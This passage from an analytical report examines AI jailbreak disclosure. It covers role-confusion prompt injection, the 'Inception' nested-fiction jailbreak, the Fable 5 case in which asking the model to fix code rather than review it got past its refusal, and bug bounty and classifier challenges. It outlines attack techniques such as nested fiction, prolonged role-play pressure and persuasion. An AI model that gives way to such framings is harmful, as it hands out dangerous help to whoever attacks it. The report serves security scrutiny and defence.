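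Results from other attackers are less reassuring, though they concern older models. The project page cites a May 2026 paper in which 11% of a set of automated attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% succeeded against GPT-5.4. Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zürich who wasn't involved in the role confusion paper, told MIT Technology Review that leading models are "much harder to prompt-inject now", but that this may not be enough for highly sensitive uses.

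OpenAI doesn't promise a complete cure either, and wrote in the Atlas post that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Ye went further, telling MIT Technology Review that there is "a real probability" that the problem is fundamentally unsolvable, but the paper doesn't establish this. It shows that four models, as their developers trained them, confuse style with role, and it leaves open how to train a model that separates the two. Training against a constantly changing attacker might teach a model to do so, because checking where a command came from would work against every attack, whatever its wording.

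OpenAI's blog post contains a hint that this could be happening. When GPT-5.6 resisted a forged chain of thought in a search result, its reasoning included the words "We have weird injected tool output instructions, ignore." The model correctly identified the text as tool output. But this is one example that OpenAI chose, and the model might have noticed only that the text looked like a familiar attack.

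Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to test whether a defence has changed how a model represents roles or has only taught it more attack patterns. Only OpenAI can run that test on GPT-5.6, but anyone with enough computing power could train gpt-oss-20b against forged reasoning and probe it before and after.

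## The "Inception" jailbreak: reported as fixed in 2025, reported working again in 2026

Developers seldom announce that they have fixed a particular jailbreak, so outsiders usually have no specific claim to check. Inception is a partial exception. Security researcher David Kuszmar found that this jailbreak worked on most of the big chatbots. CERT/CC notified the companies, kept a public list of their answers, and wrote in April 2025 that various companies had changed their services to stop it. In late 2026, Kuszmar reported that the same prompts worked on Claude.

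The attack didn't start on an open model, so nobody has an unchanging copy on which to study it. Anyone checking the fix has to rely on the public record and new tests of the chatbots.

### What CERT/CC recorded

CERT/CC published its note, VU#667211, which covers two jailbreaks, on April 25, 2025. In Inception, the user places one fictional scenario inside another until the chatbot behaves as if its usual rules don't apply. In the second, which Jacob Liddle reported, the user begins by asking the chatbot how it should not reply to something.

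Almost the same wording worked on chatbots from up to eight companies, and CERT/CC took this as a sign of a systemic weakness. That is plausible, but its note gives no success rates and describes no tests that would explain the weakness. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, though it warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get help with weapons, phishing or malware.

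| Company and chatbot | Notified in 2025 | Jailbreaks that worked | Published answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | March 6 | Both | None |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | Both | Statement of March 27 |
| Google (Gemini) | March 6 | Both | None |
| Mistral AI | March 6 | Both | None |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | March 6 | Both | None |
| Meta (Meta AI) | March 18 | Inception only | None |
| X (Grok) | April 8 | Both | None |
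| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | Both | No entry |

Five of the seven companies with an entry had 50 days' notice before publication, while Meta had 38 days and X had 17.

In describing the solution, CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had "provided statements on the issue" and altered their services, but the list contains only DeepSeek's statement. CERT/CC wrote that it had not received one from the other six companies. Those companies may have described their fixes privately, or they may have replied between April 25, when CERT/CC last updated their entries, and April 29, when it revised the note. No company confirmed in the public record that it had changed anything.

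DeepSeek didn't mention a specific fix in its statement either. The example it received apparently included what looked like the model's system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up and that nothing had leaked. It called the report a "traditional jailbreak attack", not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised only to keep improving the model's protections.

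DeepSeek may well be right about the leak, because chatbots readily invent such details. But this has no bearing on whether the chatbot gave forbidden answers, and DeepSeek didn't deny that it had. Its entry still lists it as "Not Affected" by one of the two jailbreaks, although CERT/CC names DeepSeek in the same note as a service on which both worked.

### Kuszmar's second test

Kuszmar described the new test in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr summarised the article in *Anthropic* (2026). According to this summary, Kuszmar had reported two Claude jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock offering, Kuszmar tried Inception again and found Claude vulnerable to the same prompts. Kuszmar says Anthropic didn't answer reports about this.

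According to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026), the offering took place on November 19, 2026. The second test therefore dates from around mid-November, about 20 months after CERT/CC notified Anthropic.

Anthropic had much more time to respond than iGuRu.gr's article suggests. The article says that Kuszmar had described the jailbreaks in July, which probably refers to an earlier Spectrum article of July 14, 2026, but CERT/CC had published Inception more than a year before that. In the Spectrum article, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, Kuszmar (2026) called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale research into the safety of language models.

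The number of attacks is also confusing. Kuszmar counts seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. CERT/CC's note also covers two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, but Liddle reported one of those, so Inception may be the only jailbreak in both pairs. The November test used only Inception.

This supports the claim that the jailbreak worked at least once, provided that the forbidden answers were correct. To conclude more, we would want to know which Claude version Kuszmar used and how many tries it took, and to have someone else repeat the test.

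Kuszmar also made the claim that Anthropic marked the reports "resolved". CERT/CC lists Anthropic's status as "Unknown" for both jailbreaks. Anthropic had apparently not replied publicly by December 5, when the Greek summary appeared.

### What "resolved" can mean

In a system for tracking bug reports, "resolved" is a status that someone assigns to a report. It doesn't specify what, if anything, the company changed. At least five different histories would fit the word, and they differ in how well they fit Kuszmar's result:

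| What may have happened after the report | How the same prompts could work in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic blocked the exact wording | The block had lapsed, or didn't cover the product that Kuszmar used |
| Anthropic made the attack succeed less often | Kuszmar was lucky, or tried many times |
| Anthropic fixed one version of Claude | Kuszmar used a different version |
| Anthropic fixed the problem, but a later version brought it back | Kuszmar used the later version |
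| Someone closed the report without any change to Claude | The weakness had been there all along |

Blocking the exact wording is the simplest response, and Kolter suspected that this was all any company had done about the 2023 suffixes. It is the least likely explanation for the fix reported in 2025. According to iGuRu.gr, Kuszmar argues that even the most basic blocklist would have caught the 2026 prompts, which is hard to dispute if they really were identical to the 2025 ones.

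If Anthropic only made the attack less reliable, both sides could be right. If the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 5%, a company could reasonably consider that a large improvement, but someone who made ten independent tries would still have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

The version matters because Anthropic trains each new model separately, and resistance to an attack doesn't automatically pass from one to the next. Software engineers call the return of an old fault a regression. They guard against it by keeping a test for every bug they fix and running all the tests before each release. An AI company could do the same for reported jailbreaks with very little effort, since a reported jailbreak is mostly text. Anthropic released several generations of Claude between the first report and Kuszmar's second test, so a regression is quite possible.

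To tell a regression from a fix that never happened, someone would need a dated test showing that the prompts failed at some point between the 2025 and 2026 reports. Dropbox had such a result for its repeated-token attack, because OpenAI's API was refusing the string within five days of the attack being reported. CERT/CC published nothing comparable for Inception.

The last possibility, that someone simply closed the report, is plausible. DeepSeek never claimed that the prompts failed, so its "Not Affected" status seems to rest on a judgment about what kind of problem the report described. Someone at Anthropic could have closed a report on similar grounds, especially one about jailbreaks that CERT/CC considered low in severity. This and a fix limited to one version seem the most likely explanations, but that is a guess, and Anthropic could settle the question by publishing what it did and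 when.

### Older versions that stay on sale

If a company fixes a problem only in its newest model, the older ones remain vulnerable for as long as it sells them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that a "legacy" model receives no more updates. Anthropic no longer recommends a "deprecated" model, but the model works until its set retirement date, after which requests to it fail. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own retirement dates, so a model could remain available there after Anthropic has withdrawn it.

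Because Anthropic keeps the weights behind each model ID fixed, it can protect an old model only by changing the safeguards around it.

In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch tested a jailbreak that an anonymous British researcher had used to get explicit sexual content from Claude. An automatically written Chinese summary, DoNews' *Claude Opus 4.6 被曝易遭越狱生成露骨色情内容* (2026), reports that the technique relied on role-play and psychological pressure over a long conversation. It worked on Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, but not on Opus 4.7 or Opus 5. In TechCrunch's test, Opus 4.6 produced explicit content in response to all ten direct requests. Ten is a small sample, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is still about 69%.

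According to DoNews, Anthropic acknowledged the risk, described the technique as a low-harm jailbreak, and said it was improving its safeguards with each new version. The reported response did not include a promise to fix Opus 4.6.

Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) objects that a model's age is no excuse while it is still so widely available. Anthropic offered all three vulnerable models through its API, and customers could also get two of them through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. The French site also raises the risk to minors and writes that Anthropic seems to have given no real answer to the researcher's report.

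Anthropic's position is reasonable for sexual content itself, which is far less dangerous than help with a weapon. It is a weaker reason to leave Opus 4.6 unchanged, because the model has since produced more harmful content. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October, two months after TechCrunch's test, the model wrote an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting after a prolonged conversation.

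Neither method required technical skill, and simpler ones can also work. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes experiments in which ordinary persuasion made models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google more likely to obey unsafe requests. In one experiment, changing only who was supposedly asking raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%.

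An old model can also expose a newer one's reasoning. Several companies send customers an encrypted record of a model's reasoning, and Willison describes a paper in which researchers found that all the models in a family used the same encryption key. They could give a newer model's encrypted reasoning to the weakest model in the family and jailbreak that model into writing it out. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the easiest to attack. The companies acknowledged the report, and the researchers then found that the same attacks no longer worked. Kuszmar didn't have both of these pieces of evidence, though even together they don't show what the companies changed.

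A claimed fix is easier to check, however, when old models remain available. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both available in August, so testers could try one technique on both and see that the newer model resisted it. Kuszmar or anyone else could test Inception the same way, by running the original prompts many times on every version of Claude that Anthropic still offers. If the prompts failed on an older version and worked on a newer one, that would be good evidence of a regression. If they worked on every version, it would be much harder to believe that Anthropic had ever fixed the problem in the models themselves.

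## Claude Fable 5: a disputed jailbreak, a government order and a documented fix

The public record doesn't show what, if anything, Anthropic changed after the Inception report. Anthropic documented its response to a June 2026 jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 much more thoroughly, with a timeline, a block rate and an admission that the fix made the model worse for some users. But by then the model was offline because of a US government order, and Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor.

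### Three days from release to suspension

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 is the public version, with classifiers meant to block dangerous uses.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
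| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues an export-control directive at 5:21pm Eastern time, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 15 | Security professionals publish an open letter against the order |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new classifier |

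The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. CNAS describes the directive as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

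The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with the White House by phone. Kahn adds that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the model or when it first contacted Anthropic. Even if Amazon made contact on the day of release, Anthropic had only three days to respond before the government intervened.

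### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

The government's case is hard to assess because little of it is public. Anthropic wrote that the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. According to CNAS, the administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". Officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

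CNAS also writes that the department acted when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model". This is the most serious charge against the company, but CNAS doesn't attribute it to a named official or say whether Anthropic refused or just hadn't acted yet. Anthropic's June 12 statement doesn't mention any request to fix or withdraw the model.

Accounts differ on how many jailbreaks there were. CNAS refers to researchers at Amazon and several other companies, while CyberScoop refers to Amazon and one other researcher. Anthropic understood that the government had received one jailbreak. If there were others, the public argument about severity has covered only part of the evidence.

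Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It argued that if the government recalled models over findings like this, no company could release a new one. It also said outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

That record is a bit less impressive than it sounds. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. CNAS doesn't call that jailbreak universal, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic, but skilled testers evidently didn't need thousands of hours to get something past the safeguards.

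### Moussouris's reading of the report

Before the order, Anthropic privately sent the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that she was apparently the only outside expert to have read it.

The researchers gathered open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. They asked Fable 5 to review the code for security problems, and it refused. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it complied. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

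Kahn notes that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. Moussouris didn't dispute this, but argued that defenders do the same work every day. Moussouris told The Atlantic that the result was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The review wasn't neutral, because Anthropic chose Moussouris to do it. However, Moussouris said that Anthropic wasn't paying for the review, and also serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Kahn repeats an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that consulting Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", had inflamed tensions and might have prompted the order. This is weak evidence, but if the claim is true, the order wasn't based only on the jailbreak.

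Moussouris's description mostly matches the account Anthropic published on June 30, but Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only scripts that test patches. Both could be referring to the same code, because one way to test a patch is to try the attack and see whether it fails.

The difference matters under Anthropic's rules. In a later post, Anthropic classes fixing simple flaws as benign, finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, and developing exploits as high-risk, which Fable 5 should block. Anthropic also blocks many low-risk requests as a "safety margin" to make it less likely to miss dangerous ones. It argues that Amazon's technique only unblocked requests within this margin. This describes the patches well but is less convincing for the exploit demonstration, for which Anthropic relied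 mainly on a comparison with other models.

### An open model as the developer's evidence

Anthropic used an open model to argue that a weakness in its closed model hardly mattered, whereas researchers in the suffix and forged-reasoning cases used open models to find or explain weaknesses in closed ones.

Anthropic gave the tasks in the Amazon report to less capable models. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), could identify the same flaws. Anthropic tried eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them could produce it, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

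Anthropic argues that if an attacker can do the same work with a free model, blocking that work on Fable 5 protects nobody. Kimi K2.7 supports this argument better than GPT-5.5 does, because nobody can patch or recall the copies of Kimi K2.7 that people have already downloaded. Luta Security makes a similar point about the government order, which couldn't reach foreign or open-weight models.

This is a strong argument about the report's results but a weaker one about the technique. The flaws in the code, some known and some planted, were apparently easy to find, so Amazon's test couldn't show whether the technique also gave access to the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous.

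Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". To check this, someone would have to try the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't, and Anthropic doesn't describe a test of this kind.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised the open letter, and about 100 security professionals signed it. They wrote that GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi could all review code in a similar way. Moussouris, who also signed, noted that the other signatories hadn't read the Amazon report, and nobody repeated Amazon's experiment for the letter. It therefore supports Anthropic only as informed opinion about what current models can do.

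### What the new classifier does

Anthropic worked with the government on a classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report. Anthropic reports a block rate of over 99%. News coverage such as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) quotes this figure but adds no separate measurement.

Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much it varied the wording and the code. To be 95% confident that a classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts with no failures. Even a 1% failure rate can matter if an attacker keeps trying. Anthropic responds that in the few cases that get through, the model's output may not be detailed enough to help with an attack.

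Anthropic also doesn't report how often the technique worked under the old classifier, so readers can't calculate how much the fix reduced its success rate. JailbreakBench at least had a success rate from before the suspected patch.

Anthropic also does not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocks. Users had already found Fable 5 too cautious. The open letter said that security workers joked about the model's protections on launch day.

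Moussouris had warned that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. The attempt did weaken it to some extent, but whether the behaviour has been fixed depends on what counts as a fix. Anthropic can block the kind of request that Amazon used, but a model that can repair insecure code still has to be able to find the flaws in it. Nasr and colleagues similarly distinguished ChatGPT's repeated-word exploit from the memorised text behind it.

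Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's own tests, could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration. A user who repeats Amazon's experiment might therefore see a block notice and then get much the same answer from Opus 4.8. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was minor, the classifier made little difference to attackers, although it presumably helped persuade the government to lift the order.

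Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, also tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so its praise for the old safeguards supports Anthropic's side. But Anthropic gives this verdict in one sentence, without figures, and doesn't say that CAISI confirmed the 99%.

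### What outsiders can check without the report

It is well established that Fable 5 did something its safeguards should have stopped. Anthropic confirmed this despite having every reason to deny it, and Moussouris, who read the evidence, described the same basic sequence of events.

Outsiders can't check most of the rest while the Amazon report is unpublished. Without the exact code or prompts, they can't verify the 99% figure or Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. They also can't test the old classifier. If Fable 5 blocks the technique now, that is some evidence that the new classifier works, but not evidence of how serious the jailbreak was in June.

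Outsiders can still run a rough version of the comparison. Anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K2.7 and test whether it finds and fixes known flaws in open-source code. Researchers can also measure how often Fable 5 blocks harmless coding requests, since the blocks are visible.

The safety organisation FAR.AI tested Fable 5 four weeks after its return. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its report, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

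This is useful independent evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were strong by the standards of the time. But FAR.AI tested the system after the fix, so its result can't settle the argument about June. "Held" also has a limited meaning. Within a week, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote that paper, runs FAR.AI.

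### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The two sides had no common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic proposed one that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also opened a channel for new findings on the bug-reporting site HackerOne. A fuller draft of the scale followed within days, Mitchell (2026) reported on July 4 in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

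The draft has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

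An assessor scores each criterion, and the total gives a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can then raise the level, for instance if the jailbreak exploits a basic ability that will take a long time to patch, but can't lower it.

Capability gain counts for more than the other three because a zero there ends the scoring, and the finding gets CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious. One that gets a model to do the same thing today scores zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

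Under these rules, the Amazon jailbreak could easily get the lowest rating. If weaker models can do everything in the report, the capability gain is zero, and it doesn't matter that the request was simple and easy to discover. This is sensible if the comparison with weaker models is right, but the rating then depends almost entirely on that comparison, which the developer made in June using a report that other people couldn't read.

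Measuring severity against whatever else is available has another problem. If several companies sell models with the same weakness, each can point to the others and report that the jailbreak gives attackers no gain. An open-weight model is a fairer baseline, because a patch or a recall can't take it away. Even then, a jailbreak's rating will fall whenever a better open model comes out, even if no one has fixed the flaw.

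CNAS had published its own four criteria on June 26, before Anthropic's proposal. They overlap with Anthropic's, but not completely:

| What it measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| The harm the jailbreak makes possible | Capability gain, compared with existing tools | Unlocks, from already available abilities to severe harms otherwise out of reach |
| The range of requests it works on | Breadth | Universality |
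| The kind of use it survives | No separate criterion | Depth: one exchange, a long conversation, or a long task by an AI agent |
| Who could use it | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Diffusion, from one expert team to anyone who reads a published prompt |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for a single answer may fail when an agent needs to carry out fifty steps. Mythos 5's most worrying ability is carrying out long attacks on its own.

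The bigger difference is who scores the attack. Anthropic wants to use its scale to decide its own response and to communicate with governments. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce the attack and its variants, and test it on models from different companies. The government would then choose a response, from a patch to cutting off public access. In June, the Commerce Department went more or less straight to the strongest of these responses.

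CNAS's process would have helped more in that dispute. Anthropic and the government disagreed partly about what the evidence showed, and a scoring table can't resolve that unless both sides trust whoever fills it in. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the draft scale but similarly object to developers grading their own jailbreaks, since a company looks better if it reports that its safeguards held. They would have an independent clearinghouse do the grading.

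Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in the style of CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are very close to three of Anthropic's four, so the July draft probably influenced the system. It was still a proposal, and the headline criteria don't specify who should do the grading.

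### The safeguard that Anthropic had hidden

The hidden safeguard that weakened some of Fable 5's answers about AI development was unrelated to the Amazon report. At launch, the cyber and biology safeguards visibly passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but this safeguard was meant to "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". The article is dated June 10, one day after the release. In a statement to WIRED that Willison quotes, Anthropic said, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right."

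Anthropic had hidden the safeguard to release the model sooner, since users can probe a visible one. Such probing is a real risk, because the UK AI Security Institute's method from February 2026 counts how many altered requests get past a model's defences and uses the count to improve the attack. An attacker has much less to count if blocked requests look like ordinary answers.

Anthropic also said that the hidden version of the safeguard would wrongly catch very few requests, but users couldn't check this because they couldn't see when it had acted. The people it affected were among those most likely to be measuring the model. Anyone who compared Fable 5 with a rival on AI research tasks in its first days may have unknowingly measured the safeguard's effect, and couldn't have identified and removed the affected answers afterwards.

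Under the replacement, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user sees this every time. Programs that use the API receive a reason for the refusal. Testers can now count the blocked requests and exclude them from comparisons. Outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's word that no other hidden limits remain. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop refusing this category of requests.

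## Bug bounties, usage terms and account bans: the conditions under which outsiders test

When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on the market, it invited security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne. Many of the site's programmes are bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. A bounty's rules set which flaws count, who may look for them and whether the finder may tell anyone else. Outside a bounty, a tester works under the developer's ordinary usage terms, which often forbid such testing.

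### Which flaws earn money

According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process in August 2024 for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. That may overstate it a little, because Anthropic was already running a small invitation-only bounty on its released models. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions that bounty and announces a new one, offering up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased safeguards.

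Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 the next spring (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Invited testers attacked a new set of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until May 18 and then moved to a similar programme for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic now lists its bounty among the measures it uses to meet its own safety standard for more dangerous models.

Anthropic also runs a public bounty for ordinary security flaws in its code and infrastructure. The policy it posted on HackerOne in May 2026 excludes jailbreaks. People can report jailbreaks to the company by email, but it does not promise to pay for them.

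OpenAI also divides its bounties into a private programme and a public one. It ran its first biology bounty in July 2025 and a second, for GPT-5, that autumn. In July 2026 it made the biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Its public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers other problems, such as web pages that hijack an AI agent, and excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026).

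Google launched its AI reward programme in October 2025. The top basic reward is $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Bonuses can raise this to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Who may enter | Do jailbreaks count? | May finders publish? |
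|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic classifier bounty, May 2025 | Unreleased safeguards against weapons misuse | $25,000 | Invited applicants | Universal ones | Not mentioned at launch |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme, 2026 | Cyber jailbreaks | Not mentioned at launch | "Security researchers", with no further detail | Yes | Not mentioned at launch |
| Anthropic security bounty, 2026 policy | Code and infrastructure | Not given in the policy | HackerOne users, except those under sanctions | No | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
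| OpenAI Bio Bounty, July 2026 | Biology safeguards, now on GPT-5.6 | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Universal ones | No, they sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls | Not mentioned at launch | The public | No | Not mentioned at launch |
| Google AI reward programme, October 2025 | Attacks on users' data and accounts, theft of model weights | $30,000 with bonuses | The public | No | Not mentioned in launch coverage |

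Most bug bounty programmes that anyone can join exclude jailbreaks, and those that pay for jailbreaks usually choose their testers. Fable 5's programme may be an exception, depending on terms that Anthropic didn't announce.

Google leaves jailbreaks out of its reward programme because it doesn't consider such a programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It wants users to report them through buttons in its products instead. OpenAI excludes issues such as a model using rude language or repeating what a search engine would find, but it will consider other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. These exclusions are fairly reasonable, because a company that paid for every improper answer would get thousands of reports, and few would identify anything it could repair.

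Several of the best-documented attacks on closed models would earn no bounty. Google's earlier reward rules (Google, 2023) excluded outputs that seem to be copyrighted text, so extracting most of a Harry Potter book from Gemini wouldn't have qualified. The 2025 programme does pay for stealing part of the model's weights.

OpenAI's public bounty also requires that an attack in which a web page hijacks an agent work at least 50% of the time. This keeps OpenAI from chasing flukes, but an attack that works 20% of the time would still be useful to someone who can plant the same text in a thousand emails.

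### The classifier challenges of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic has published far more about its classifier bounties than OpenAI has about its biology rounds. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first bounty. The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two added classifiers. One checked the user's input. The other estimated, at every token the model wrote, whether the full answer would be harmful, and could stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

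Anthropic invited 405 people and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To win the full $15,000, a tester needed a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in two months. Anthropic then put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for the public to attack from February 3 to 10, 2025, and reported the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

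| | 2024 bounty | February 2025 demo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Answered every question | Nobody | Four |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |
| Money | Up to $15,000 on offer | $55,000 paid |

The 3,000 hours in the first column is a cautious figure. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort at 4,720 hours based on usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

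In the demo, the safeguards held for five days. Over the last two days, four participants or teams got through all eight questions. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working together, used what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was borderline, because it needed changes for some questions and Senft-Grupp had to supply parts of the last answer. The other two winners used several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

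Anthropic at first offered no money. On the third day it announced prizes of $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first person to clear every level by any means. It later decided to pay the other two finishers as well.

Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week so that people could test a fixed system, but outsiders can no longer try the winning jailbreak on it.

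### Why "no universal jailbreak found" is a narrow statement

Anthropic truthfully wrote that testers had found no universal jailbreak in 2024, and it wrote the same about Fable 5 in June 2026. Testers can extract dangerous information without a universal jailbreak, and in 2024 they did extract some. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, but the best tester still answered six when Sharma and colleagues required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's. Someone who needed only those six answers would not need a universal jailbreak.

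Sharma and colleagues also left one report out of the result, although it had looked like a universal jailbreak. A programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer, and the researchers attributed this to the deployment, not the classifier. Leaving the report out makes sense for judging the classifier, but the system that participants were attacking still gave them text after an answer had been flagged.

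Anthropic also wouldn't have wanted to sell that prototype, because it refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run. Its strictness made it harder to get past. Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when Claude had no classifiers. This was a large improvement, but those prompts were a weaker test than two months of people trying to win money.

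The table doesn't show that the 2024 system was stronger than the one in the demo, because finding no universal jailbreaks in the 2024 system wouldn't have been surprising even if it had been no stronger. If both systems yielded a universal jailbreak about once in 3,700 hours, as the demo did, 4,720 hours of work would produce 1.28 of them on average, and none with probability e^(−1.28), or about 28%. This calculation treats all hours as equal, which they aren't, since one very good jailbreaker may achieve as much as a hundred beginners.

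The demo was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also pointed out that in normal operation it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers when it learned of a weakness. But the grader made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and by Anthropic's estimate 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second try. Most participants ran the grader again.

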